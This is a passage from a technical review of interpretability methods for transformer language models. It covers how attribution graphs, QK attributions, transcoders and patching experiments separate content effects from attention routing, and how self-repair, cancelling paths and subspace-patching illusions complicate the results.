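Most signals now use a single direction, which makes them easier to describe. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from texts where it was strong, then had a language-model judge check whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. Passing the test shows only that a description does better than chance.

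ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. It also draws edges only into a head's queries and keys, so it omits information that reaches the head through its values. An attribution graph with frozen attention traces information through the values but not through the queries and keys.

### One task, several circuits

ACC++ needs only one forward pass per prompt, so researchers can compare circuits between prompts instead of averaging over them. Franco and colleagues traced circuits for indirect-object prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. They measured the distance between two circuits as the share of distinct connections across both that appear in only one.

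In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more and smaller groups, which followed the wording of the prompt. Averaging over all the prompts would combine these groups into a single circuit that may not match the circuit for any one prompt.

The difference in GPT-2 small is largest at mover head 9.9. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that is described as marking the second item in a parallel pair. Inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the signals are described as more general cues about sentence structure. The combined signals that head 9.9 receives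 at the final position point in partly opposite directions in the two cases.

Franco and colleagues interpret these as distinct mechanisms, but they may partly be two settings of one mechanism. The inhibition signal that Merullo and colleagues found steers the mover head away from the first or the second name depending on its sign, so it would likely have opposite signs in the two sentence types. The written descriptions differ, which favors two mechanisms, but they are the least certain part of the evidence.

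The researchers also compared English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts in a multilingual model, mGPT. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so the languages share many components but use partly different signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and the genetic distance between languages was 0.88, though four languages provide only six pairs.

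### When a high score loses

Kamath and colleagues calculate attributions, including negative ones, at every position, but have no automatic way to find the competing positions that matter. Explaining the score of the position with the highest score therefore only partly explains why the head attends there.

Because positions compete for attention, a head can prioritize one over another. Suppose position A scores 6, B scores 3 and two others score 0. A gets about 95% of the attention and B about 5%. If A is missing, B gets about 91%. The QK attributions for B are identical in both cases because its score hasn't changed. Only comparing the scores shows that the head attends mostly to A when A is present and mostly to B otherwise.

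How much attention a position gets also depends on the number of candidates. A position that scores 2 gets 79% of the attention against two candidates that score 0, but only 27% against twenty. The same feature match can dominate in a short text and have little effect in a long one. In models with rotary embeddings, distance also affects attention, so if a text mentions several aunts by name, the feature pairs alone might not explain why the head attends to the most recent one.

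### Heads on ordinary text

An explanation from a single prompt may also describe only a small part of what a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows a head's attention across a large body of text and calculates QK attributions for any pair of positions.

Some explanations hold up well, such as the one for a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that performs a loose form of induction on rhymes. In a poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because the QK circuit matches a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. Only this matching is loose, since the OV circuit then copies the line break just as it would in an ordinary induction head.

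Another head was already known to measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also connects the pieces of long words and of years. For example, the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. QK attributions explained individual cases correctly, but they also suggested that the head would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

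The head that selects multiple-choice answers has a broader role, and none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In sentiment classification and dialogue, it also attended to content the model had marked as relevant and copied it. The key features for these tasks are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head may have a single general function, though they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

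A fourth head attends to the item that does not belong. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign, the head attended from the country's name most strongly to the foreign city 98% of the time. The QK circuit produces this pattern by reversing the similarity between a country and its own cities. After the average over countries or cities is subtracted, their average cosine similarity is +0.17 in the residual stream, but −0.47 between the country's query and the cities' keys.

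On ordinary text the pattern is less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head put 87% of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" on the word "a". The word alone doesn't explain this, because an earlier head had carried Zambian features from the name of a Zambian nonprofit to the "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to 8%, as the rule predicts. But when "Ivory Coast" was replaced with each of 51 other African countries, the median was only 27%, so naming a country other than Zambia accounts for only part of the original 87%.

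### Functions spread over several heads

All these methods explain one head's scores at a time. If several heads share a function, each head's pattern may be hard to interpret even though their combined effect is simple. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with concepts spread over many neurons.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary attempts to find better units. They first trained an attention replacement layer, made of many simple heads, to reproduce the output of an original attention layer. They penalized the rank of the QK and OV circuits to try to give each function its own head. Some of the new heads performed recognizable functions, such as induction, but the results were messy. The researchers suspect their training setup was at fault, but could not resolve the problems.

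The researchers then trained multi-token transcoders, whose features read at one position and write at another. Each feature moves information between positions using its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Many features had clear attention patterns in an 18-layer model with 100,000 features per transcoder. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret.

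Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. A mixture can always imitate a single head, so it should never do worse, and the evidence is how much better it did. Functions may also be spread over layers. A sparse autoencoder trained jointly on the values of two layers needed about half as many active features as two trained separately. The more recent *HeadVis* treats such indirect evidence cautiously and reports no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model.

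Multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, so they can't explain where those patterns come from. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild the patterns from pairs of query and key features, in which each query feature interacts only with its paired key feature. About a thousand induction features, including some for surnames and for syllables, accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Adding more features did not help, and the method did not reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active features.

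The researchers suspect that pairs of single directions are too simple for the task and have moved on to features that match several directions at once. Luger and colleagues also expect some functions to need many directions, and the answer-selection head may be an example. Researchers who separated such a function from the others in its head would still have to describe what it matches.

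## Using forward and backward methods together

An attribution graph or a breakdown of an attention score is a hypothesis about what the model does. It describes a simplified version of the model, so it needs to be tested, and one way to do that is to perturb the model itself. Tracing back from the answer can also reduce the number of perturbations needed. If 5,000 features are active on a prompt, testing each one's effect on the answer takes 5,000 runs, but tracing back first may cut the list to 20.

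Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, a software library for working in this order. In one demonstration, they had Gemma 2 2B name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Tracing back from "Austin", they found features for Texas, and they found features for California using a similar prompt about Oakland. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. This is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital. It is weaker evidence about how much "Austin" normally depends on the Texas features, because they also added a strong signal for California.

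### Constrained and iterative patching

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to the MLP outputs of several layers, which makes it harder to change than a single head. Suppose a layer-1 feature writes 1 unit to layer 2's output and 1 unit to layer 3's, and in the original model the unit at layer 2 causes the one at layer 3. If an experimenter subtracts 1 unit at each layer during an ordinary run, layer 3 loses 2 units, because its MLP already writes 1 unit less after the change at layer 2. Over many layers, this double counting can become large.

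Ameisen and colleagues avoid it with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, take the MLP outputs from the original run, and adjust each output in the range by the change in what the feature writes there. They hold these outputs fixed and let only the layers after the range respond. In the example, layer 3 then loses exactly 1 unit.

The drawback is that no MLP inside the range can react to the intervention. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, changing a layer-3 feature does not affect the outputs of the MLPs in layers 4 and 5. If it covered the whole model, the experiment would test nothing, because the experimenter would have set every MLP output in advance. The "Analytics" features in the acronym prompt, for instance, act mainly through features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing them to level off when the range ended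 just before layer 13, and to shrink as the range extended to include those later features.

Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond. The experimenter changes the source, recomputes the transcoder features that read from the next layer, writes their new outputs into the stream, and repeats this until the end of the range. The method captures indirect effects, but only as the transcoder represents them, and errors accumulate because each step encodes and decodes the features. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges. The library by Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default, but Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching in layers 16–21 for the Texas experiment. Two studies that report "feature interventions" may therefore have measured different things.

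### How well attribution graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues first checked their graphs on individual prompts by reversing the sign of a group of features and measuring what changed. In the acronym prompt, suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial. When the model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features greatly changed the logit for "basketball" but affected the other group less. This fits the graph, where the two groups lie on parallel paths.

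For 36+59, the graph contains one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size mostly intact. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. By that logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

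These checks are fairly lenient. The researchers usually changed several features at once, looked mainly at the direction of the effects, and used the layer range that gave the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the model's answer, so the researchers had to push them to negative multiples of their original activation. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

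They also ran two broader tests on 20 prompts, removing each feature in the graph in turn. A feature's influence, summed over all its paths, predicted the change in the model's output better than its direct edge to the output did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation. For pairs of features, the Spearman correlation between the source's influence on the target in the graph and the measured effect of removing the source was 0.72, so the graph's ranking accounts for about half the variance in the measured ranking. Influence has no sign, so the comparison uses absolute values and doesn't check whether the graph is right about which sources raise a target and which lower it.

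Another test compared the whole local replacement model with the original model. The researchers made the same change to both at one token, for example by perturbing an early feature or adding a random direction, and compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of 2 − 2 · 0.8 = 0.4, so the changes here seem to differ mostly in direction.

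The match worsened considerably over the following layers, and the size of the changes became much less accurate than their direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization causes the errors in size, since it changes with a perturbation in the original model but stays fixed in the replacement. Larger dictionaries did not solve the problem and matched the direction slightly less well.

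| Check | Result | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing groups of features on selected prompts | Mostly as the graph predicts | Frozen |
| Removing each feature and measuring the output | Influence is the best of three predictors | Not stated separately |
| Removing each feature and measuring later features | Spearman correlation of 0.72 | Not stated separately |
| Perturbing both models and comparing them one layer later | Cosine about 0.8, normalized error about 0.4 | Frozen in both models |

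The last column affects how to interpret the results. Ameisen and colleagues state that they freeze attention in their perturbation experiments, and they repeat this in the appendix for the comparison of the two models. They don't mention attention there when they describe the two removal tests, so the general statement presumably covers those too. They report no test in which attention could respond.

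### What agreement means when attention is frozen

When attention is frozen, some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment is automatic. Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C → output, and an experimenter suppresses A. B's input falls by almost exactly the amount shown on the A → B edge, because the experiment and the graph use the same vectors, OV circuits and attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues therefore say that experiments are nearly forced to confirm direct edges. If the patching range ends at B's layer, the experiment is guaranteed to confirm the edge.

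The main test is whether C and the output change as predicted. B is a transcoder feature, but the original model has an ordinary MLP at that layer. When B's activation falls, the MLP may or may not write less of what B is supposed to write. If C and the output do change as predicted, the transcoder has probably captured something about how the MLP works.

Such a result supports the content path from A to the output, but it provides no evidence about routing, because both the trace and the test held attention fixed. A missed routing effect can even count as agreement in the 0.72 correlation. In the Aunt Sally sentence, for example, the graph and a test with frozen attention should both show little effect from the first "Aunt", even though the answer depends on that word.

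The same limitation affects studies that apply the method. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) verifies its circuits by zeroing or amplifying features with attention frozen, and describes this as isolating the MLP pathway. Frozen heads still carry changed content between positions, so the experiment covers more than the MLPs. But it misses any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends.

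### Separating content from routing

None of these papers sets out a full procedure for separating the two effects, but techniques from several of them can be combined into one:

1. Trace back from the target with attention frozen. Record the main sources, the features in between and, where possible, the heads that carry each edge.
2. Change a source in the original model, holding all later attention patterns at their original values. The change in the target is the content effect, F.
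3. Make the same change again and let attention respond. The change in the target is now the total effect, T.
4. Calculate T − F, which is the routing effect plus its interaction with the content effect.
5. Find the heads whose attention changed. Change the source only in what their queries or keys read, and leave their values alone.

The trace in step 1 tends to miss sources that act only through routing, so steps 2 and 3 should also cover sources that it ranks low. One way is to perturb each token in turn, which takes only 60 runs for a 30-token prompt.

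The runs in steps 2 and 3 must differ only in whether attention is frozen. If normalization is free in one run and fixed in the other, or the patching ranges differ, T − F will also include the effect of that difference. Even when only attention differs, T − F includes more than the heads' direct effect on the target, because later MLPs and normalization respond to the changed attention. If removing a source lowers the target by 0.6 with attention frozen and by 2.0 with attention free, perhaps 0.5 of the additional 1.4 comes directly from the heads and 0.9 from an MLP feature that switched off when the heads' output changed.

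To separate routing from the interaction, the experimenter records the attention patterns from step 3 and inserts them into one more run that is otherwise unperturbed. The resulting change in the target is the routing effect, and the rest of T − F is the interaction. In the earlier example with one head and two positions, T − F was 1.00, of which 0.75 was routing and 0.25 interaction.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar split for individual heads, patching either the attention pattern or the OV output alone. For one head in a condition called FRONT, the recovery score was 0.35 with the pattern patched and 0.88 with the OV output patched. These scores add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a single effect. The OV patch also scored higher in the examples from two other conditions, while both patches had substantial effects in the fourth.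 The balance between content and routing can therefore vary with the prompt, and a result from one set of prompts may not hold for another.

For step 5, researchers can use path patching, as Wang and colleagues did for the mover heads' queries. Changing queries and keys together as well as separately is useful because the attention score multiplies them. If a match needs a signal of 1 in both the query and the key, and a corrupted run has 0 in both, restoring only one of them gives 1 · 0 = 0, while restoring both gives 1 · 1 = 1. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, which restored the queries, keys and values of one attention layer singly, in pairs and all together. In one case, restoring keys and values together was enough to return a copying task to its normal accuracy.

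Step 5 can understate how much the chosen heads contribute if other heads compensate for them. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when the heads they steer stop attending to a position, heads in later layers start attending to it instead. Repeating the step with the other heads' attention patterns frozen shows how much the chosen heads contribute without this compensation.

### Perturbations that create their own routing

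T − F describes the intervention that the experimenter made, which may affect attention in a way that the source normally does not. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) demonstrates this for interventions along a learned direction. Whole-state patching is ordinary activation patching of an entire vector. If Δ is the difference between the two runs' vectors and a is the gradient of a head's attention score with respect to the vector, the score changes by approximately

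aᵀ · Δ

An intervention along a direction d of length 1 replaces only the part of the vector that lies along d. The score then changes by approximately

(aᵀ · d) · (dᵀ · Δ)

and the largest value this can reach is ½ · (aᵀ · Δ + ‖a‖ · ‖Δ‖).

Suppose a has length 2, Δ has length 3, and the two are perpendicular. Whole-state patching then leaves the score unchanged, because the head reads none of the difference between the runs. But patching only along the direction halfway between a and Δ raises the score by (2 · 0.707) · (0.707 · 3) = 3, enough to increase a position's share of the head's attention from 5% to about 51%. A training procedure that searches for the direction with the largest effect on the answer may well find one like this. T − F would then be large, even though the real difference between the runs does not affect the head's attention.

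Researchers can guard against this by repeating steps 2 and 3 with whole activations from a real run. If the routing effect appears only with the learned direction, it is probably an artifact of the intervention.

### Reading the results

The table below gives the most likely interpretation of each combination of results. These interpretations are inferences from how the methods work, and no study has tested them as a set. A "traced path" is a sizeable path from source to target in the frozen-attention trace.

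| Traced path? | Effect with attention frozen? | Effect with attention free? | Most likely reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model uses the content path, and attention may strengthen or weaken it | Compare the sizes of F and T, then hold features along the path fixed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Changed attention offsets the lost content | Insert the new attention patterns into an unperturbed run |
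| Yes | No | Yes | The source acts through routing, and the traced path is wrong or another path cancels it | Change only queries or keys, then test each step of the path |
| Yes | No | No | The original model does not use the path, or another path cancels it | Test each step with other paths held fixed |
| No | Yes | Yes | The trace missed a content path | Trace without pruning and check the error nodes |
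| No | Yes | No | The trace missed a content path, and changed attention offsets it | Trace without pruning, then insert the new patterns into an unperturbed run |
| No | No | Yes | The source acts by changing where heads attend | Change only the queries or keys of heads whose attention moved |
| No | No | No | The source does not matter here, or other components compensate | Remove likely backups too, and try another replacement value |

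The inhibition heads in the indirect-object task should show an effect only when attention is free to change, because they act on the mover heads' queries. A traced direct edge should almost always show an effect with attention frozen, since constrained patching nearly guarantees it. Finding a traced path but no effect under frozen attention is therefore informative mainly when the path runs through other features.

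Experimenters need a baseline to judge whether changing a feature has "no effect." One reasonable baseline is the effect of changing unrelated features by the same amount on the same prompt. A feature then counts as having an effect only if changing it has a clearly larger effect than this baseline. Experimenters should also repeat the runs on several prompts.

If the results point to attention, two further experiments can locate the route. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) applies both to a transformer that produces two-digit answers. The first blocks attention from the output positions to a particular input digit, starting with the shallowest layer and adding deeper ones, then repeats this from the deepest layer upward. This can show at which depths the output needs access to the digit. The second replaces the keys and values at that digit with those from another prompt and checks which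 prompt's answer the model gives. This tests what information the route carries, but it changes routing and content together. Replacing only the keys would show whether the digit affects where the output positions attend, and replacing only the values would show what they read from it.

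## When the methods disagree

Inspecting the weights and perturbing the model can lead to opposite conclusions about the same connection. The interpretations suggested above for each combination of results are only the most likely ones, and most have alternatives. Ruling out those alternatives requires examining what happens between the source and the target.

### A strong path with little effect

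Two components can have a large virtual weight between them even when removing the source component hardly changes the output. The weight may be interference with no useful function, attention may not route information along that path, or later components may compensate for the removal.

A small transformer that reads Nietzsche's writings one character at a time has an unused path. The OV circuit of one of its 24 heads seems to contain a rule for closing brackets. When the head attends to an opening bracket, it raises the logit of a closing bracket with a strength of 0.556, close to the 0.594 for quotation marks, the character it copies most strongly. When it attends to a closing bracket, it makes another one less likely.

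To apply the rule properly, the head would have to attend to brackets that are still open, but its QK circuit doesn't distinguish these from closed ones. In a test with quotation marks, the head turned out to be an induction head. In a test with brackets, it attended most to the most recent opening bracket. In "A (B (C) D", it attended more to the second opening bracket than to the first, even though only the first is still open. The evidence is a handful of hand-written sentences, and attending to the latest opening bracket may be good enough for pairs that aren't nested. But the OV circuit alone suggests a far more capable mechanism than the head turns out to have.

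An experimenter can test for an unused path by setting the head's attention weight on the source position to 1 and running the later layers. If the target then changes as the virtual weight predicts, the path works and is unused only because the QK circuit directs attention elsewhere. If the head was already attending to the source, something after the attention step must explain the disagreement.

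Wang and colleagues first found later components compensating for removed ones in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over from the mover heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they measured the direct contribution to the logit of the most likely next token and the total effect of replacing the layer's output with its output from another prompt. The replacement removes the direct contribution and may also break later components, so they expected the total effect to be at least as large, but it was smaller on most prompts and in most layers.

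In the examples in "The Hydra Effect", replacing the output of one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the same token. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but this model was trained without dropout.

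McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with the formula

y = x + f

where x is what the removed component contributes and f is what a later component contributes. With erasure, f is always −x, so y is 0 whether or not x is there. With self-repair, f is 0 while x has its usual value u, and becomes u when x is gone, so y stays at u. Removing x changes nothing in either case. The difference is that an eraser is already at work in the ordinary run, while a backup becomes active only after the removal.

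Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one head at a time on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect on the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They found self-repair in several model families, and some of it involves no later component at all. The final normalization divides the stream by a factor S, and removing a head usually makes the stream shorter. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

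Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where S′ is the factor after the removal. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, ΔDE is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in normalization hides more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

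Much of the rest came from a few MLP neurons that erased less once the head was removed. In Llama-7B, where the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the most active neuron often made up for 10% of one head's direct effect, but different neurons did this on different prompts. The amount of repair also varied so much between tokens that no single correction factor could correct perturbation results. On some tokens, removing the head improved the prediction. To limit these problems, Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing normalization, avoiding replacement with zeros and patching single paths.

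Both studies measure repair of direct effects on a logit, so they reveal little about heads that act through routing. Rushing and Nanda mention that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, but call this evidence anecdotal.

The Aunt Sally experiment suggests that routing can have backups too. Kamath and colleagues needed to steer fewer than half as many heads once they froze the attention patterns of the rest. This shows only that the other heads' response to the steering favored "Sally". If this is a hydra effect, as they suspect, those heads should attend more to "Sally" during the steering, and inserting their new attention patterns into an otherwise unchanged run should raise the logit for "Sally".

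More recent evidence suggests that some apparent repair is part of normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven open model families, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both contributions are equally long, the second layer reverses about a fifth of what the first one wrote. The correction also grows with the size of the earlier contribution. Removing a layer's output therefore also removes the correction to it, which makes the total effect smaller than the direct effect even though no other component has taken over the layer's function.

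Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so the backup heads there probably have another cause. In the OLMo models, the pattern was absent early in pretraining and strengthened later, so it is a result of training, not of the architecture.

Comparing the components between the source and the target in both runs separates these explanations:

| Explanation | In the original run | After removing the source |
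|---|---|---|
| Attention doesn't use the path | The head delivers almost nothing from the source | Little changes anywhere |
| Later components erase the contribution | They already work against it | They work against it less |
| Backups take over | They contribute little | They contribute more |
| Normalization hides the loss | The stream has its usual length | All remaining contributions grow by the same factor |

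### An effect without a direct path

Conversely, changing a source can clearly affect a target even when the direct virtual weight between them is close to zero or an attribution graph contains no path from one to the other. This has four likely causes, and experimenters can test each one by repeating the perturbation with one more part of the model held at its original value.

| Possible cause | Example | What to hold fixed |
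|---|---|---|
| The source changes where heads attend | "National" in the acronym prompt, as its researchers suspect | Later attention patterns |
| The source acts through other features | "Accountant" features and the article "an" | The features in between |
| The source changes the normalization | A last-layer head in Pythia-160M | Normalization factors |
| The feature dictionary misses part of the activity | The scrambled request that Haiku refused | The part of each MLP output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct |

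Routing is the first thing to check when the researchers built the graph with frozen attention, as they did for the multiple-choice question about World War II.

Normalization can produce an effect even when the virtual weight is zero. In the equation above, ΔDE is then 0, but the first term remains. With a logit of 15 and a ratio of 1.02, removing the source raises the logit by 0.3. Normalization can also reverse the sign of an effect. In Pythia-160M, no attention or MLP layer takes the output of a last-layer head as input, so only the final normalization can change in response to that output. When Rushing and Nanda replaced one such head's output with zeros, the correct token's logit sometimes rose, even though the head had been adding to it.

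Reconstruction error is harder to isolate. After the perturbation, an experimenter could split each MLP's new output into the transcoder's prediction and the remainder, then restore the remainder to its original value. If the effect disappears, it ran through activity that the transcoder doesn't represent. The graph then has a gap that a longer path between the known features won't fill.

These causes can be steps on a single route. Suppose a source makes a head attend to a new position, and what the head reads there switches on an MLP feature that drives the target. Freezing either the attention or the feature removes the whole effect, so adding the two reductions would count it twice. To find the order of the steps, the experimenter can freeze attention and check whether the feature still switches on.

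### Two paths that cancel

A source can have large weights to a target along two paths and still have little influence on it, because the two contributions largely cancel. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a case in a one-layer model, where the researchers could list every path. The target feature is active on line breaks, mainly in blocks of declarations in languages such as Java and C#. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. The newline token has only a weak positive weight, and the strongest negative weights come from the whitespace tokens on which the feature is sometimes faintly active.

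The feature's two inputs from position nearly cancel, although the feature appears to measure how far into the text the model has got. One input is direct, and the other comes through attention, since every token that a head reads carries its own position. Turner and colleagues measured both inputs at every position in 271 texts. Regressing one on the other gave a slope of −0.993 with an r² of 0.912, so when the direct input rises by 1, the input through attention falls by almost 1 on average. Their sum is roughly constant, and at its largest it supplies only about 30% of what the feature needs to become active.

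Attention switches the feature on by bringing in content from earlier in the code, such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this content, but the other tokens' negative direct weights keep the feature off. To use invented numbers, if the threshold is 10 and attention supplies 12, a newline with a direct weight near 0 passes the threshold, while a tab with a weight of −5 reaches only 7. The newline's small weight is therefore also misleading, because the feature detects newlines through the negative weights on the alternatives.

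Perturbation experiments on this feature could also give contradictory results. The direct input depends on the position of the newline, and the attention input depends on the positions of the tokens it attends to. Changing the position vector only at the newline would break the balance between the two inputs and make position look important. Shifting every token by the same number of positions should change both inputs but leave their sum about the same. Both experiments would need frozen attention patterns, because position vectors also affect the attention scores in this model.

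To find out whether two paths cancel, an experimenter can cut each path alone and then both together. If the target moves by +4 after one cut, −4 after the other and 0 after both, the paths were cancelling before anyone intervened. A backup path gives a different result because it contributes only when the main path is cut. Cutting either path alone changes little, but cutting both changes a lot.

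Finding the opposing input is much harder in a model with dozens of layers, because it may arrive through any of billions of routes. In such a model, a large weight from a source is weak evidence that the source influences its target until someone has added up the source's other paths to that target.

### A perturbation that opens a new path

Some perturbations affect the output through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction of an activation vector instead of the whole vector. To patch direction v from prompt A into prompt B, they compute

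new activation = h_B + (vᵀh_A − vᵀh_B) · v

where h_A and h_B are the component's activations on the two prompts. Researchers often find v by distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradients to look for the direction whose patch best changes the answer as intended.

Their argument has four premises:

1. A patch along v can work only if the two prompts differ along v and if later layers respond to changes along v.
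2. Two unrelated directions can supply these properties. A disconnected direction differs between the prompts, but no later weight reads it. A dormant direction could change the output, but has the same value on both prompts.
3. The direction halfway between them has both properties. Patching along it takes the difference from the disconnected direction and writes half of it along the dormant one.
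4. MLP layers have plenty of disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output.

DAS can therefore find an effective direction in a layer that plays no part in the computation. Makelov and colleagues expect such a direction to exist in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

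They illustrate the third premise with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units have values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. Suppose x = 1 and we patch from a run with x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 4 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged.

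Makelov and colleagues then looked at the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where inhibition heads send the mover heads a signal about the position of the repeated name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after the layer. For each patch, they measured how often the model switched to the other name and how much its preference for the right name fell, with 100% meaning that the preference was gone.

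| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction removes almost half of the model's preference for the right answer, but only if the direction includes a disconnected part that has no effect by itself. Copying the MLP's entire activation from the other prompt slightly strengthens that preference. The direction in the residual stream works almost as well without its disconnected part, and patching the whole stream confirms that the signal is there. The false path through the MLP affects routing because the patch writes a position signal that the mover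 heads read in their queries.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the developers of DAS, respond in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (This is not the Wu who led the looped-transformer experiments.) Their main objection is that removing the disconnected part also disqualifies good directions. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the accepted carrier of the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the whole direction gives 5, but patching along the remainder gives only 1.8, which is 20% of the change, so by this test the correct explanation would count as an illusion.

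This is because real inputs produce only some of the activations that a layer could have, and these need not be perpendicular to the directions that later weights ignore. Wu and colleagues therefore regard the supposed illusions as discoveries about how a network distributes its representations. They also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patches in MLP layers switched at most 4.2% of answers, compared with about 85% in their own work on another model, so they conclude that the search failed to find any relevant structure.

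Makelov and colleagues had already argued against judging by whether the answer switches. Several components usually contribute to a signal in this circuit, so a component that reliably removes half the preference matters even if it seldom changes the answer alone. They had also considered an interpretation that fits the reply, in which the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel and the patch separates them. They think this is implausible because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP layer between communicating components.

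The reply works against the test with the disconnected part, which can't settle the matter by itself, but is weaker against the whole-activation patch. If the MLP normally carried a usable position signal, copying its activation from a sentence with the other name order should have weakened the right answer, but it did not. Two signals could still be canceling each other, which can be checked by examining natural activations. If the supposedly dormant direction hardly varies between ordinary prompts, there is no second signal for the patch to uncover.

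### The same heads in different tasks

The virtual weights between two heads can't depend on the model's current task, but the measured effect of one head on the other can. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (October 2026), Mohapatra and Bassett tested five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on short descriptions of a graph. Each description states whether there is an edge from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. With the same stated facts, they asked the models either whether the path A to B to C exists or whether the direct edge from A to C exists.

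The researchers chose three heads per model, H1 to H3, and one later point in the residual stream. They pushed a head's output up and down along a fixed direction at the last token and measured the response further on:

influence = (response to +δ − response to −δ) / 2δ

They measured everything in standard deviations and set δ to 2. In the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, H1's influence on H2 was −0.0145 under the path instruction and +0.001 under the direct-edge instruction. H1's influence on H3 more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. These effects are small, since pushing H1 by one standard deviation moves the later heads by one or two hundredths of a standard deviation. But the relative pattern of influence changed with the task in all five models.

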